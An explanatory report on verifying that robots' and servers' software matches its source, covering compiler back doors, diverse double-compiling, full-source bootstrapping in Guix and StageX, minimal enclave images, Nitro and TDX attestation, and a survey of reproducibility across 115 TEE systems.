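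Public examples are scarce, and the one that *StageX* (Grove and Vick, 2026) quotes is only an anecdote. The programmer Mick Stute describes a compiler that detected one researcher's program and swapped in altered source files each time anyone compiled it, adding subliminal messages. The attack is somewhat fragile, because a trigger that looks for particular source code can stop working when programmers rewrite that code. Wheeler thinks this helps defenders less than it seems to, since an attacker can plant several triggers and programmers may mistake a misfiring one for an ordinary bug.

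### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's remedy is to use a second, unrelated compiler as a check. Even uncompromised compilers turn the same source into different machine code, so the two compilers' output can't be compared directly. But if both compile a third program correctly, the two resulting programs must behave the same. If that program is itself a compiler, both versions must produce identical files from the same source.

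Say the city wants to check compiler A, which its makers compiled with an earlier copy of itself, and has an unrelated compiler T. The procedure, diverse double-compiling, has three steps:

1. Compile A's source with T.
2. Compile A's source again, using the compiler that came out of step 1.
3. Compare the second result, bit for bit, with the copy of A that the maker uses.

| File | Compiler that made it | Behaviour | Style of machine code |
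|---|---|---|---|
| First result | T | A | T |
| Second result | First result | A | A |
| Maker's copy, if honest | A | A | A |
| Maker's copy, if corrupted | Corrupted A | A plus back door | A |

The first result is very different from the maker's copy, because T generated its machine code. But it works as A should, so it generates machine code the way A does, and the second result is identical to an uncorrupted copy. The second result can't be identical to a corrupted copy, because no corrupted compiler was used to make it.

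If A's makers used a different compiler, perhaps an older version of A, the city has to start from the source of that "parent":

`second result = compile(source of A, compile(source of parent, T))`

If the two copies match, the maker's copy corresponds to its source. Wheeler defines this as always behaving as the source specifies, provided that the machine running it works correctly. Somebody still has to read that source, and the parent compiler's source if it is different.

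Wheeler's proof also assumes that T handles the language as A's source requires, including any non-standard features, and that A always gives the same output file for the same input. The city also needs good reason to believe that T, the machines used for the test and the comparison program contain no back door that affects this test. T can be slow or limited, and it can even contain malicious code that affects only other programs.

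As with any rebuild, a mismatch may have an innocent cause, so Wheeler suggests first repeating the process that supposedly produced A. He found that this often fails because organisations keep incomplete records. Even if it succeeds, the compiler may still be corrupted, because a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself exactly.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of a Lisp compiler, and GCC. The city uses T only as a check because T may be too slow or lack features, and because an attacker would only need to corrupt T if the city used it for everything. With T as a separate check, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, plus one more for each further test with another compiler.

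### From 357 bytes to GCC

The other answer is to stop relying on ready-made compilers. GNU Guix is a Linux distribution and package manager that borrows much of its design from Nix. Like other distributions, it has to start from some already compiled programs. These once took up 250 MB. Nieuwenhuizen's *GNU Mes* describes how developers cut them to 130 MB by removing GCC and its companions, and then to 60 MB by replacing the shell and other basic tools. In 2023, GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a graph of more than 22,000 packages that starts from a 357-byte program.

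That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source is such a file. For example, one line contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments. A person can strip out the comments, convert the digits and get the program's exact 357 bytes. For this reason, GNU Guix's manual counts the compiled seed as source code.

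Each program in the chain then builds a more capable one:

1. Hex0 builds hex1, which leads through assemblers and a linker to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in the Scheme language, including a better C compiler.
3. That compiler builds TinyCC, a small C compiler that can also compile itself.
4. With TinyCC and old versions of a few other tools, Guix builds GCC 2.95.3, a release from 2001.
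5. Several more steps lead to GCC 4.9.4, which can compile C++ and from which Guix can build current versions.

The build has to go through such an old GCC because GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since version 4.8.0, released in 2013. The GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, has needed Python to build it since 2018. Guix's developers complain that each new dependency of this kind creates another chicken-and-egg problem, and they want the maintainers of GNU software to take some responsibility for it.

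Besides the 357-byte seed, Guix in 2023 still needed a ready-made 25 MiB copy of Guile, another Scheme system, to run the first build steps. This copy is about 73,000 times the size of the seed, too large to check by eye. A corrupted copy could in principle alter the files that pass through it. A 2024 release of Mes added support for the Scheme versions of the shell tools, which had depended on Guile. Nieuwenhuizen listed removing that dependency from the Guix chain among the next steps.

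The 2023 chain also ran only on PC processors. GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support RISC-V, a processor design that came out long after it, so a developer had to add RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5.

Guix's developers regard Thompson's attack as a symptom of being unable to build everything from source. Wheeler's method doesn't require building everything from source, and it can check a compiler that people already use without changing how they install it.

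The two approaches also work well together. A compiler built up from the seed makes a good T, so the city could use it to check the robot maker's compiler and then go back to ordinary rebuilds.

Guix released version 1.5 in January 2026, its first release in three years. Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports more than 12,500 new packages and a switch to yearly releases. Bitcoin Core's developers, who use Guix for their builds, began testing the new version that month. They had to install Guix by hand on some machines because Debian had dropped its Guix package (*build: guix package was removed from debian*).

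Not everything installed through Guix is built up from the seed. *Announcing the first Guix-Science release!* (Garbage, Tournier and Pastor Pérez, 2026) describes a separate collection of scientific software with looser rules on pre-built components. The collection's first release, in September, specifies the exact Guix revision it works with, so users can recreate the combination later. A city would still need to check whether any of the robot's software came from pre-built parts.

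### StageX and its signatures

StageX is a smaller distribution that follows Guix's route and adds a rule that no single person or computer should be trusted. Its packages are container images, which standard tools can download and run. According to StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping*, its version of hex0 is 181 bytes long, and the chain has four stages:

| Stage | What it adds | Size of the image |
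|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assemblers, a linker and a simple C compiler | about 2 MB |
| 1 | Mes, TinyCC, then GCC 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0, all 32-bit | about 300 MB |
| 2 | Compilers that run on 32-bit PCs but produce 64-bit programs for PC and ARM processors | about 700 MB |
| 3 | GCC 13.1.0 and build tools as 64-bit programs | about 1 GB |

Stage 2 matters for robots because many of them have ARM processors. A compiler on a PC can produce the ARM programs, so the chain doesn't have to start on ARM.

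Brousseau's *Reproducible builds made easy* explains how StageX builds a package. The recipe lists the hash of every source file and of every tool image it uses. One step downloads the sources and stops if a hash doesn't match. The next step compiles them without network access, so the build can't fetch anything the recipe doesn't list. The tool images have their own recipes, and following these back leads to the seed. Listing the hashes ensures that everyone who reads or builds the source has the same copy, but it doesn't make the source any safer.

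At least two maintainers then build each package on their own machines and sign the hash if their results agree. The eight maintainers are spread across North America and Europe, and StageX's *Decentralized Multi-Sig Signing* lists the hardware devices that hold their keys. StageX's *Release Process* includes a check that blocks publication of any image with fewer than two signatures. The check only counts signatures, so it can't detect a maintainer who signs a colleague's hash without rebuilding the package. Outsiders can run the build themselves and compare the result with the published hash.

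StageX's tutorial goes too far when it concludes that identical results on different machines leave "no room for hidden compiler backdoors". Two maintainers with the same corrupted compiler would get the same corrupted file, and both would sign it. The tutorial also treats a compiler's ability to rebuild itself identically as evidence against tampering, but Wheeler shows that it is not. The signatures protect users against a dishonest maintainer or a hacked machine, and the bootstrap chain protects them against Thompson's attack.

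Brousseau, whose employer Turnkey helped pay for StageX, rates it 100% reproducible, against about 90% for Guix. The comparison favors StageX, which has only a few hundred packages and can leave out difficult ones. In *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, a November 2026 interview by Bressers (2026), StageX's founder Lance Vick said that two people can now each build the whole distribution from the seed and get identical files. Vick and Anton Livaja are building a hosting service, Caution, on StageX.

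### Costs and remaining trust

Building the whole chain takes a lot of computing. Stage 1 of StageX alone draws on hundreds of packages, and each GCC can be built only after the one before it. StageX's *Reproduce Builds Locally* lists Vick's machine, which has a 32-core workstation processor. The city could rebuild the compiler once, keep it, and recompile only the robot's program for each update. If it downloads the compiler instead, it relies on the people who signed it.

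Some languages make the chain much longer. Go is fairly easy, since three versions of its compiler lead back to GCC, but each version of Rust needs the version just before it. Brousseau credits John Hodges with a starting point, a compiler called mrustc that is written in C++ and can build Rust 1.54. That version builds 1.55, and so on up to the present. Rust's developers publish a new version every six weeks, so the chain grows by eight or nine compilers a year. StageX has left out Haskell and Ada because they lack a similar path. Nvidia distributes many of the libraries that run AI models on its chips only as compiled files, and no chain of compilers can rebuild those without their source.

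Reading all this code is probably a bigger obstacle than compiling it. Wheeler warns that an attacker could put a back door in one version of a compiler's source and remove it from the next version's source, while the compiled program continues to pass the back door on. Reviewers therefore have to read the old versions in the chain as well as the latest, and few people have much reason to study a version of GCC from 2001.

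In both projects, the seed normally runs on a Linux kernel compiled with an ordinary compiler, and StageX also needs a program to run its containers. A corrupted kernel could change a file as the seed writes it. Building on several different systems makes such a change harder to hide, but the systems that StageX's maintainers list (QubesOS, Debian, Arch Linux and Fedora) all use Linux. Guix's developers called the kernel an open question in 2023. In the mailing-list thread *GNU Mes 0.27 released*, a contributor describes a possible answer, builder-hex0, which can start the chain directly from a computer's boot sector without Linux.

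Even then, a back door could remain in the computer's firmware or processor. Thompson warned that one in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". StageX's maintainers build on processors from different manufacturers, so a back door in one company's chips should produce a mismatch between their builds. The city has no such check on the robot's own processor.

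## EnclaveOS and other minimal system images

StageX supplies packages, but a machine starts from a complete system image. The security company Distrust, which also started StageX, makes EnclaveOS, a tool for building very small Linux images. According to the project's code page, Distrust's *EnclaveOS*, an image has a footprint of less than 5 MB and by default contains only a kernel and the one program the user wants to run.

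EnclaveOS is meant for servers, not robots. Suppose the robots get their routes and local speed limits from a planning program on a server that the operator rents in Amazon's cloud. The city wants to know that this program is the published one.

### What EnclaveOS leaves out

With EnclaveOS, the city has to rebuild only the kernel, the planning program and the libraries it uses, instead of thousands of packages. The image has no package manager and no shell for typing commands, so the operator can't log in and change things, and an intruder who takes over the program has few tools to use. Debug versions open a shell, so the city has to check that its reference values don't come from a debug version.

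EnclaveOS also has no system disk. The build packs all files into one archive, which the kernel unpacks into memory at startup. The measurement covers the whole archive, so altering any file in it changes the measurement. If an intruder changes a file in memory, the change disappears at the next restart, though it may do harm until then.

The kernel has no code for TCP/IP, the protocols computers use to communicate over the internet. This removes a large body of code that somebody would have to read, and it prevents remote attackers from sending the machine network traffic. The planning program still has to reach the robots, so it sends its messages through a virtual socket, a direct channel to a neighbouring system that has the network connection. The operator controls that system and could read or change anything that passes through it, so the program has to encrypt and authenticate its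 messages. The operator can still delay or drop them.

Distrust also disables most other unneeded kernel features. The kernel is still by far the largest piece of code left to review, and few cities could review it themselves.

In EnclaveOS's full design, a host system with no network connection starts two virtual machines, one for the sensitive program and one that controls the network card. The processor stops each machine from reading the other's memory. The public version is more limited, and Distrust describes it as a proof of concept that supports only Nitro, Amazon's system for isolated virtual machines. The companies Turnkey and Mysten Labs have adapted the approach for production.

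### From source code to a signed report

A Nitro enclave is a virtual machine that Amazon splits off from a server the customer rents. *Establishing verifiable security*, a guide by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the company Fireblocks, describes these enclaves as having no permanent storage, interactive access or outside network connection. EnclaveOS therefore leaves out little that a Nitro enclave would have supported.

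Turnkey, which manages cryptographic keys for digital wallets, builds its enclaves from StageX packages. Brousseau, in *Remote attestations are useless without reproducible builds*, reports that the image files are identical whoever builds them. If the planning program used the same method, it would go through these steps:

1. The maker compiles the kernel and the planning program from fixed versions of the source and tools.
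2. A build tool packs the program into an archive, with the files in a fixed order and with fixed timestamps.
3. The tool joins the kernel, the kernel's start-up options (its "command line") and the archive into one enclave image file.
4. The operator copies the file to the rented server, which gives up some of its memory and processors to the enclave. Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among virtual ones, measures the image and starts it.
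5. The city sends a nonce. The planning program passes it to the hypervisor, along with a public key that the program has just made, and the hypervisor signs both together with the register values.
6. The city checks the signature against Amazon's root certificate, checks the nonce, and compares the register values with those from its own rebuild.

The city can then encrypt messages with the public key, knowing that only the program it has checked can read them.

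AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers. PCR stands for "platform configuration register", a name that Amazon took from the TPM.

| Register | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole software image |
| PCR1 | The kernel and start-up files |
| PCR2 | The application |
| PCR3 | The Amazon access role of the rented server |
| PCR4 | The rented server itself |
| PCR8 | The certificate of whoever signed the image |

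Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by a security firm that studied the file format, gives the formulas for the first three:

`PCR0 = H(zeros || H(kernel || command line || all archives))`

`PCR1 = H(zeros || H(kernel || command line || first archive))`

`PCR2 = H(zeros || H(all other archives))`

H is SHA-384, and "zeros" means 48 zero bytes. This is the TPM's rule applied once to an empty register, so the city can compare each register with a single expected value, without a log.

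The PCR formulas join the pieces without marking the boundaries between them. For example, if the archives were short lists of numbers, (12, 34) followed by (56) would give the same sequence as (12) followed by (34, 56). Both pairs would have the same PCR0, although PCR1 and PCR2 would differ. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but recommends checking all three registers.

Brousseau writes that PCR1 equals PCR2 in Turnkey's images because the start-up archive also serves as the final file system. By Trail of Bits' formulas, an image with a single archive would instead have equal values in PCR0 and PCR1, and PCR2 would contain the hash of empty input. It is safer for the city to calculate the values from an image it has rebuilt than to rely on anyone's description.

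The image file also has a metadata section, which none of the registers cover. According to Lib.rs, a directory of Rust software, one of Amazon's image-building tools records the current time there unless the user overrides it. Two builds can therefore produce different files with the same register values. The city can ignore this difference as long as it doesn't rely on the metadata.

An operator might start the genuine image in debug mode, which opens a console for watching the program. Amazon's hypervisor then reports zeros in all the registers, so the city has to reject any report with all zeros.

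### Amazon's tools and Amazon's word

Unlike Turnkey, most customers build images with a tool that converts a container image into an enclave image. According to AWS's *nitro-cli build-enclave*, the tool can do this on any Linux computer, inside or outside Amazon's cloud, so the city could run it too. But the tool adds a kernel, a start-up program and a driver that Amazon compiled in advance.

Trail of Bits built these three files from Amazon's published source and got different hashes from the ones Amazon supplies. The firm thought a different configuration probably explained the kernel mismatch. The start-up program and the driver each had one hash on a rented server, another in Amazon's code repository, and a third in the firm's own build. These differences aren't evidence of tampering, but ruling it out would require taking the files apart and explaining the differences.

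Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, calls the standard process "generally not reproducible", and Brousseau agrees. The guide by AWS and Fireblocks seems to contradict them, since its example uses the same Amazon tool and it describes the register values as reproducible. The guide makes them reproducible by fixing the version of everything it names, including the tool. Anyone with the same version of the tool gets the same precompiled files, so their values match, but nobody has connected those files to source code.

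The guide's own example fixes the versions of five Ubuntu packages but not of their dependencies, which include the compiler. A city that follows the same instructions two years later may get a newer compiler and so build a different program. Turnkey avoids both problems by taking its kernel and build tools from StageX. Brousseau says StageX maintains a kernel for Nitro because Amazon doesn't offer one that is signed and reproducible, or even a recent one.

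Even after a perfect rebuild, Amazon remains in the trusted computing base because it owns the machines, writes the hypervisor that takes the measurements, and holds the keys that certify the reports. If Amazon were dishonest or an intruder controlled its systems, the reports could contain any values. Trail of Bits contrasts this with Intel's SGX, where Intel certifies the reports and a separate company usually runs the machines. The hypervisor's code for reading image files is also secret, so Trail of Bits had to work out its behaviour by feeding it altered files.

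How much this matters depends on who the city is worried about. A delivery company that rents a server from Amazon can't forge Amazon's signature, so the report is good evidence even if the city distrusts the company. It would be much weaker evidence if Amazon ran the delivery robots itself.

### Virtual machines that start from a disk

On Nitro, the measured file contains the whole system. Most confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company can't read it, instead start from a disk, like an ordinary PC. *Trustworthy confidential virtual machines for the masses* (Galanou, Bindlish and colleagues, 2023) explains that AMD's measurement then typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first code that runs. The operator could keep the approved firmware and replace the kernel, the planning program or both without changing the attestation report.

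Galanou and colleagues fix this in their system Revelio by extending the measurement one layer at a time. Their firmware has an empty table for the hashes of the kernel, the small start-up file system (the "initrd") and the kernel's command line. The cloud company's hypervisor fills in the table before the processor measures the firmware. When the firmware receives the three items, it hashes them and stops if any hash doesn't match the table. The hypervisor could put the hash of an altered kernel in the table, but this would change the firmware's measurement and therefore the report.

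The disk itself may hold many gigabytes, and hashing all of it at every start would be slow. Linux has a feature called dm-verity that avoids this with a tree of hashes. It divides the disk into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Here is a disk of four blocks, with the toy rule (10a + b) mod 97 to combine two hashes a and b:

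| | Original disk | Third block altered |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the blocks | 12, 34, 56, 20 | 12, 34, 57, 20 |
| First pair combined | 57 | 57 |
| Second pair combined | 95 | 8 |
| Root hash | 83 | 93 |

When the planning program reads the third block, the kernel hashes the block, combines the result with the stored hash 20, combines that result with the stored hash 57, and checks that the final result is 83. It doesn't have to read the other three blocks. The stored hashes don't need protection, because with a good hash function nobody can find false ones that produce the same root. With the usual settings, each group has 128 hashes instead of two, so a 1 GB disk needs only three levels.

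Revelio puts the root hash in the kernel's command line, which the firmware's table covers. If the operator alters a file without changing the root hash, the kernel rejects the altered block. Changing the root hash to match the altered file changes the command line, and therefore the report. The measurement also covers the kernel and the initrd, which contain the code that makes these checks.

For large systems, dm-verity works better than EnclaveOS's in-memory archive. A robot's AI model may take up many gigabytes, and dm-verity can check each part as the program loads it. However, the machine needs more code to do this, all of which must be correct.

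Amazon also rents out ordinary virtual machines that start from a disk and have a virtual TPM. A city can't verify the operator's software on these machines by checking only the register PCR0, although PCR0 identifies the whole image in an enclave. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that PCR0 and PCR1 are constant on these machines so that Amazon can update its early start-up code.

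Many customers move an ordinary, changeable system to a confidential virtual machine and expect it to become secure. *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026), a talk at the All Systems Go! conference by engineers including Vitaly Kuznetsov of Red Hat, compares this in many cases to "security theater". The speakers have added features to Linux that they believe help, but they acknowledge that unchangeable systems have distinct advantages.

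### Images from existing packages

Few projects can build everything from a seed as StageX does. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, used to build its images for Intel's TDX with Yocto, a tool for making a custom Linux system from scratch. Flashbots' *Beyond Yocto* describes the company's switch to mkosi, which assembles images from the packages of an existing distribution. Flashbots chose Debian and so benefits from Debian developers' years of work on reproducibility.

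Given the same packages and settings, mkosi makes the same image bit for bit. It also writes a list of every package in the image. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* offers outsiders three levels of checking:

| Check | Time | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild every package from source | Several hours | A package that doesn't match its source |
| Look up every package on reproduce.debian.net | Seconds | A mismatch that Debian's rebuilders have already found |
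| Assemble the image from Debian's packages and compare it with the published one | One ordinary build | A change that Flashbots made while assembling the image |

When Flashbots described the quick lookup, the script looked up the results for the latest version of each package, which could differ from the fixed version in the image. Flashbots planned to archive Debian's signed results so that users could match the exact versions.

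Flashbots argues that to hide a back door, an attacker would have to break into Debian's build servers, the separate rebuilding servers and Flashbots itself, and that any outsider who ran the full check would still expose it. This argument applies to packages that don't match their source code. A back door in the source code or in a shared compiler would pass all of these checks, and Flashbots acknowledges that users still have to trust the source code and the compiler.

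Revelio's build is weaker in this respect. Galanou and colleagues remove the usual causes of differences between builds, such as timestamps and the random IDs of the machine and its disk partitions. To stop package versions from changing, they install the packages once, publish the result as a container image, and start each later build from it. Everyone who uses that image gets the same system, but they have to trust whoever made it unless they check its packages separately.

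Nix can also produce Nitro images. Imamura used it with a tool from the bank Monzo in place of Amazon's own.

Similar images also work on small computers that are closer to those in robots. *Immutable, Fully-Confined Debian Server Images, Even on a Raspberry Pi 3*, a talk given at the All Systems Go! conference in 2026, presents a prototype that uses mkosi and dm-verity and confines every process with AppArmor rules. The prototype runs on the Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap computer from 2016, with minor changes to the security model.

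In May, Canonical (2026) released Ubuntu Core 26, a commercial system of this type that it promotes partly for AI programs on devices. Canonical offers up to 15 years of security updates, which would cover a robot's whole working life. It emphasises that each component is signed, but a signature doesn't show that a component was built from its published source code, which is what a rebuild checks.

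### What changes after the start

Because EnclaveOS and Revelio images can't be changed, each update requires a new image, with new register values, and a restart. The city has to rebuild each version before approving it. It also has to withdraw approval from old versions, because an operator could otherwise restart the server with last year's image, whose flaws are public, and still send a report that matches the approved values.

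Amazon suggests that a service can avoid approving every version by accepting any image with the right PCR8, which identifies the signer. This is convenient for a company that controls its own signing key. But the city would lose the main benefit of the rebuild, because the maker could sign an image without the speed cap and PCR8 would stay the same.

Updates also complicate storage. Revelio encrypts its data disk with a key that the processor derives from the measurement, so only an identical system can read it. A new version has a different measurement, so it gets a different key. Before each update, the old version has to check that the new one is genuine and then give it the data or the data's key.

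The report also has to cover any settings that the planning program loads after startup, such as speed limits. The safest fix is to put the settings in the image. If they have to change often, the measured program can hash them and put the hash in the field that Nitro reports have for the program's own data.

The same applies to programs and AI models that the machine downloads. The measured program can contain the expected hash of each download and reject any download that doesn't match. On Intel's TDX, it can also add each download's hash to a register that Intel leaves free for applications.

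None of this stops an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program, since dm-verity checks data only when it is read from the disk. Galanou and colleagues do not monitor the running system, so they block all unauthorised incoming connections, including remote logins. Distrust likewise states that EnclaveOS does not defend against flaws in the user's own program.

### Amutable

Amutable, a Berlin company, is trying to make updates and configuration part of what machines attest to. It announced itself in January 2026 with the aim of bringing "verifiable integrity" to Linux. heise's *Secure Linux* reported that it wasn't yet clear what the company would build, but that its founders include Lennart Poettering, who created systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

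In October, Amutable opened sign-ups for a private preview of Amutable Foundations. *Amutable Foundations is a Linux system with no SSH* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes machines that have no package manager or remote login and can be changed only with a new signed image. Amutable argues that configuration almost always lies outside signed images, where hardware can't measure it, so its build system puts configuration into signed images too.

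Each machine sends a signed report when it starts and at regular intervals afterwards. A central service compares the reports with the state the owner has declared. An update spreads to more machines only while those already updated can prove they are in a good state. The owner can also withhold a database password from any machine with an outdated configuration.

Rudra (2026), in *Systemd Creator's Startup Opens Signups for Private Preview of its Linux System*, adds that the images are reproducible and that the update tool checks for attempts to install old versions. Amutable has released its tools for building and distributing images as open source, but it has not stated a license for the central service.

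The product's customers are the people who run the machines, and it would help them find out whether an intruder has changed a robot. The city, however, would need to receive the reports itself and check them against its own rebuilds. Amutable lets machines without suitable hardware sign reports with an ordinary software key. The city would have to reject those reports, because an operator could copy the key and sign anything with it.

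### Two machines that check each other

So far the city has done all the checking. But the planning server may also need to check a robot's software before sending it customers' addresses, and the robot may need to check the server's software before obeying it. The two programs can't each contain the other's expected hash, because adding the robot's hash to the server's program changes the server's hash. Putting that new hash in the robot's program then changes the robot's hash, so the server's copy is out of date, and every further update causes the same problem.

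One solution is to let a third party distribute the hashes, but then both sides have to trust it. Another is to run the same image on every machine, so each can use its own hash as the reference value for the others. The image then has to contain the code for every role, which is wasteful when one machine drives on pavements and the other plans routes.

Imamura's solution is to give each program the means to reconstruct the other's source code, and to calculate the hash from that. It rests on a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which implies that a program can always have access to its own source. A later version covers several programs at once. For any two behaviours f and g that we can program, there are two programs a and b such that, for every input x:

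`a(x) = f(a, b, x)` and `b(x) = g(a, b, x)`

In other words, each program can use the full source code of both as if somebody had handed it over as extra input.

The construction uses the same trick as the self-printing program in Thompson's attack. Both programs contain an identical block of data, which holds a template for the robot's program, a template for the server's program and a short function. The function takes a program's name and the block, inserts a copy of the block into that program's template, and returns the program's exact source. Neither template contains a hash, which avoids the endless loop. The server reconstructs the robot's source, builds the image from it, calculates the register values, and compares them with the robot's report. The robot does the same for the server.

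This works only if the build is reproducible, because the server needs the exact image that the robot started. Imamura tested the method on two Nitro enclaves that each rebuilt the other's image with Nix. Deriving the register values took just under 7 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for a version that only hashed the source. These were toy enclaves that did nothing else. A real planning program would take longer to build, and each machine would have to carry the other's build tools and inputs, which would make its image larger.

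The test covered only the calculation of reference values, and the enclaves did not exchange or check signed reports. Updates are also awkward, because changing one program changes the shared block, which changes the hashes of both. Imamura proposes a way to limit this to the programs that depend on the changed one, but two programs that check each other will always have to change together. One advantage is that the city can reconstruct both programs from the source of either, so it can see exactly what each one accepts.

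### Forged reports and several roots of trust

All these methods assume that the signing key stays inside the hardware. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that recovered attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign a report with any register values while the machine runs different software. Distrust compares this to burglars in a film looping a security camera's footage.

Even a perfect reproducible build doesn't prevent this forgery, because anyone can use it to calculate the register values the forger needs. The nonce doesn't prevent it either, since the forger can sign a fresh one each time. The operator already has physical access to the robots, but to attack a rented server it would need access to the cloud company's building or help from its staff.

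Distrust addresses this by requiring reports from several independent roots of trust. A machine might have both a TPM and a processor that can attest, and the city would assume the machine was compromised unless both reports matched the rebuilt image. A service could also run on separate machines with processors from different companies, so that breaking one design wouldn't be enough to deceive the city. Different hardware measures the same image in different ways, so the city needs a reproducible image to predict each result.

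Comparing answers from machines with different kinds of processor protects integrity better than secrecy. If two machines hold the same patient records, an attacker who breaks into either one can read them, and Distrust acknowledges that a second kind of processor doesn't prevent this. Comparison can also be difficult when an AI model's output is partly random, because two uncompromised machines may then give different answers. Distrust expects a determined attacker with unlimited physical access to succeed eventually.

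The roots of trust also have to be independent of each other. Distrust's plans for Amazon's cloud list both a TPM and Nitro, but the TPM there is virtual, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places its root of trust within the Nitro system as well. Reports from both would therefore depend on Amazon. Adding a report from an AMD or Intel processor would add a root of trust from a second company.

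The public version of EnclaveOS can currently use only Nitro's reports, and Distrust lists support for other companies' hardware as planned. Turnkey also ran its enclaves only on Amazon when Brousseau described them, but it planned to add other clouds and its own machines to stop depending on one company.

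## A survey of 115 attested systems

Turnkey and Flashbots both set out to let outsiders rebuild their images, which most developers of attested systems have not done. In September 2026, Wilde and colleagues published a study of 115 systems that run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), nearly all on Intel or AMD processors. They managed to reproduce the measurements of ten.

### Selection and method

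The survey started with 232 projects from Awesome SGX Open Source, a public list on GitHub, and 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. SGX, Intel's older design, isolates a single program, called an enclave.

A project stayed in the sample if it ran in a TEE or supplied part of a program that did. Its developers must also have changed the code since January 2020, and must not have archived it or marked it as unsuitable for real use. The team left out marketplace products that a customer could buy only after talking to the vendor. This left 95 projects from the list and 21 products from the marketplaces, with one project in both groups. The study counts versions of the same program for different processors separately.

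To check a build, an outsider needs the source code and a reference measurement, either published or calculated from a released file. For systems with both, the team compiled the latest release using the public instructions, extracted its measurement, and compared it with the reference. If the build failed or the measurements differed, the team asked the developers for help and tried again.

The team compared its builds with published references, not with signed reports from running servers. A match therefore shows that the source code produces the release, but not that any server is running that release.

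### Ten matches

| Result | SGX | SEV-SNP (AMD) | TDX (Intel) | Not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 14 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Source only | 57 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Reference only | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Both, but no match | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Match with developers' help | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Match from public documents | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 95 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 115 |

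Of the 115 systems, 88 lacked published source code, a published reference to compare builds with, or both. The study counts all 88 as unreproducible, although 59 of them had published source code, and some of those may well compile identically for everyone. Without a reference, an outsider could check this only by getting a signed report from a running copy.

Of the other 27, the team compiled 25 without help. The remaining two needed components that were no longer available, which was also the main reason old Android apps from F-Droid failed to build.

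Seven systems matched from public documents alone. One was Signal's contact discovery service, which tells users of the messaging app which of their phone contacts also use it. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) reports that both sets of published instructions for rebuilding an earlier version failed. So developers can fix broken build instructions in a few years if they want to.

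Academic prototypes make up 31 of the 115 systems. None of them matched, and only one had a reference. Excluding them raises the success rate from 8.7% to about 12%.

The sample also leans towards SGX, which accounts for 95 of the 115 systems. Products that require talking to the vendor could have better or worse records. Their vendors may show source code to paying customers, but the public can't check that.

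The study is more informative about the servers that support robots than about the robots. Many small devices have ARM processors with a TEE called TrustZone, which Wilde and colleagues left out because it has no built-in remote attestation. In *What You Trust Is Insecure*, Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone. Securing small connected devices was the most common purpose, at 30%, and protecting AI models accounted for another 12%.

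### Build tools and processors

Wilde and colleagues also asked whether some build tools do better than others. They left out the academic projects and sorted the other 84 into four groups. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the counts.

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% | 10–82% |
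| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 3–60% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 2–52% |
| Unspecified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% | 1–15% |

Nix, Bazel and Yocto all make developers list a build's inputs exactly. Docker packages a program with the system it needs, following a recipe called a Dockerfile. If all four groups had the same underlying rate, differences this large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time (p = 0.012).

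Most of the contrast comes from the last row. If we compare the first group with the two Docker groups combined, which had four successes in 20, the same kind of test gives p ≈ 0.33. The sample is too small to show that Nix does better than Docker, although there are good technical reasons to expect it. The last row is also hard to interpret, because a product without public source code usually doesn't reveal its build system either, so it probably counts as an "unspecified" failure whatever tools its developers use.

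Developers who choose Nix may also care more about reproducibility in the first place. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a practice from the habits of the developers who adopt it, in a study of 34,005 packages from four public collections, including PyPI. Some packages come with a signed record of the source revision they were built from. These packages were easier to verify than others, by 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points, even when the researchers ignored the records and worked out the revision by other means. Using the records added at most 3.6 points, so most of the advantage came from the working habits of developers who publish them.

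The success rates by processor were 9.2% for SGX, 28.6% for AMD's SEV-SNP and zero for the three TDX projects. The test gave p = 0.099, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Wilde and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't depend on the type of TEE. That conclusion seems too strong, because a test with so few successes can easily miss a real difference. All four SEV-SNP systems with both source code and a reference matched without help, compared with three of the 22 SGX systems.

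The hardware may not be the reason, though. SEV-SNP is newer than SGX, and at least two of the four projects had earlier SGX versions that outsiders couldn't reproduce from the public instructions. Their developers may have learned from those versions. The successes are also not fully independent, since Microsoft and Edgeless Systems account for two each.

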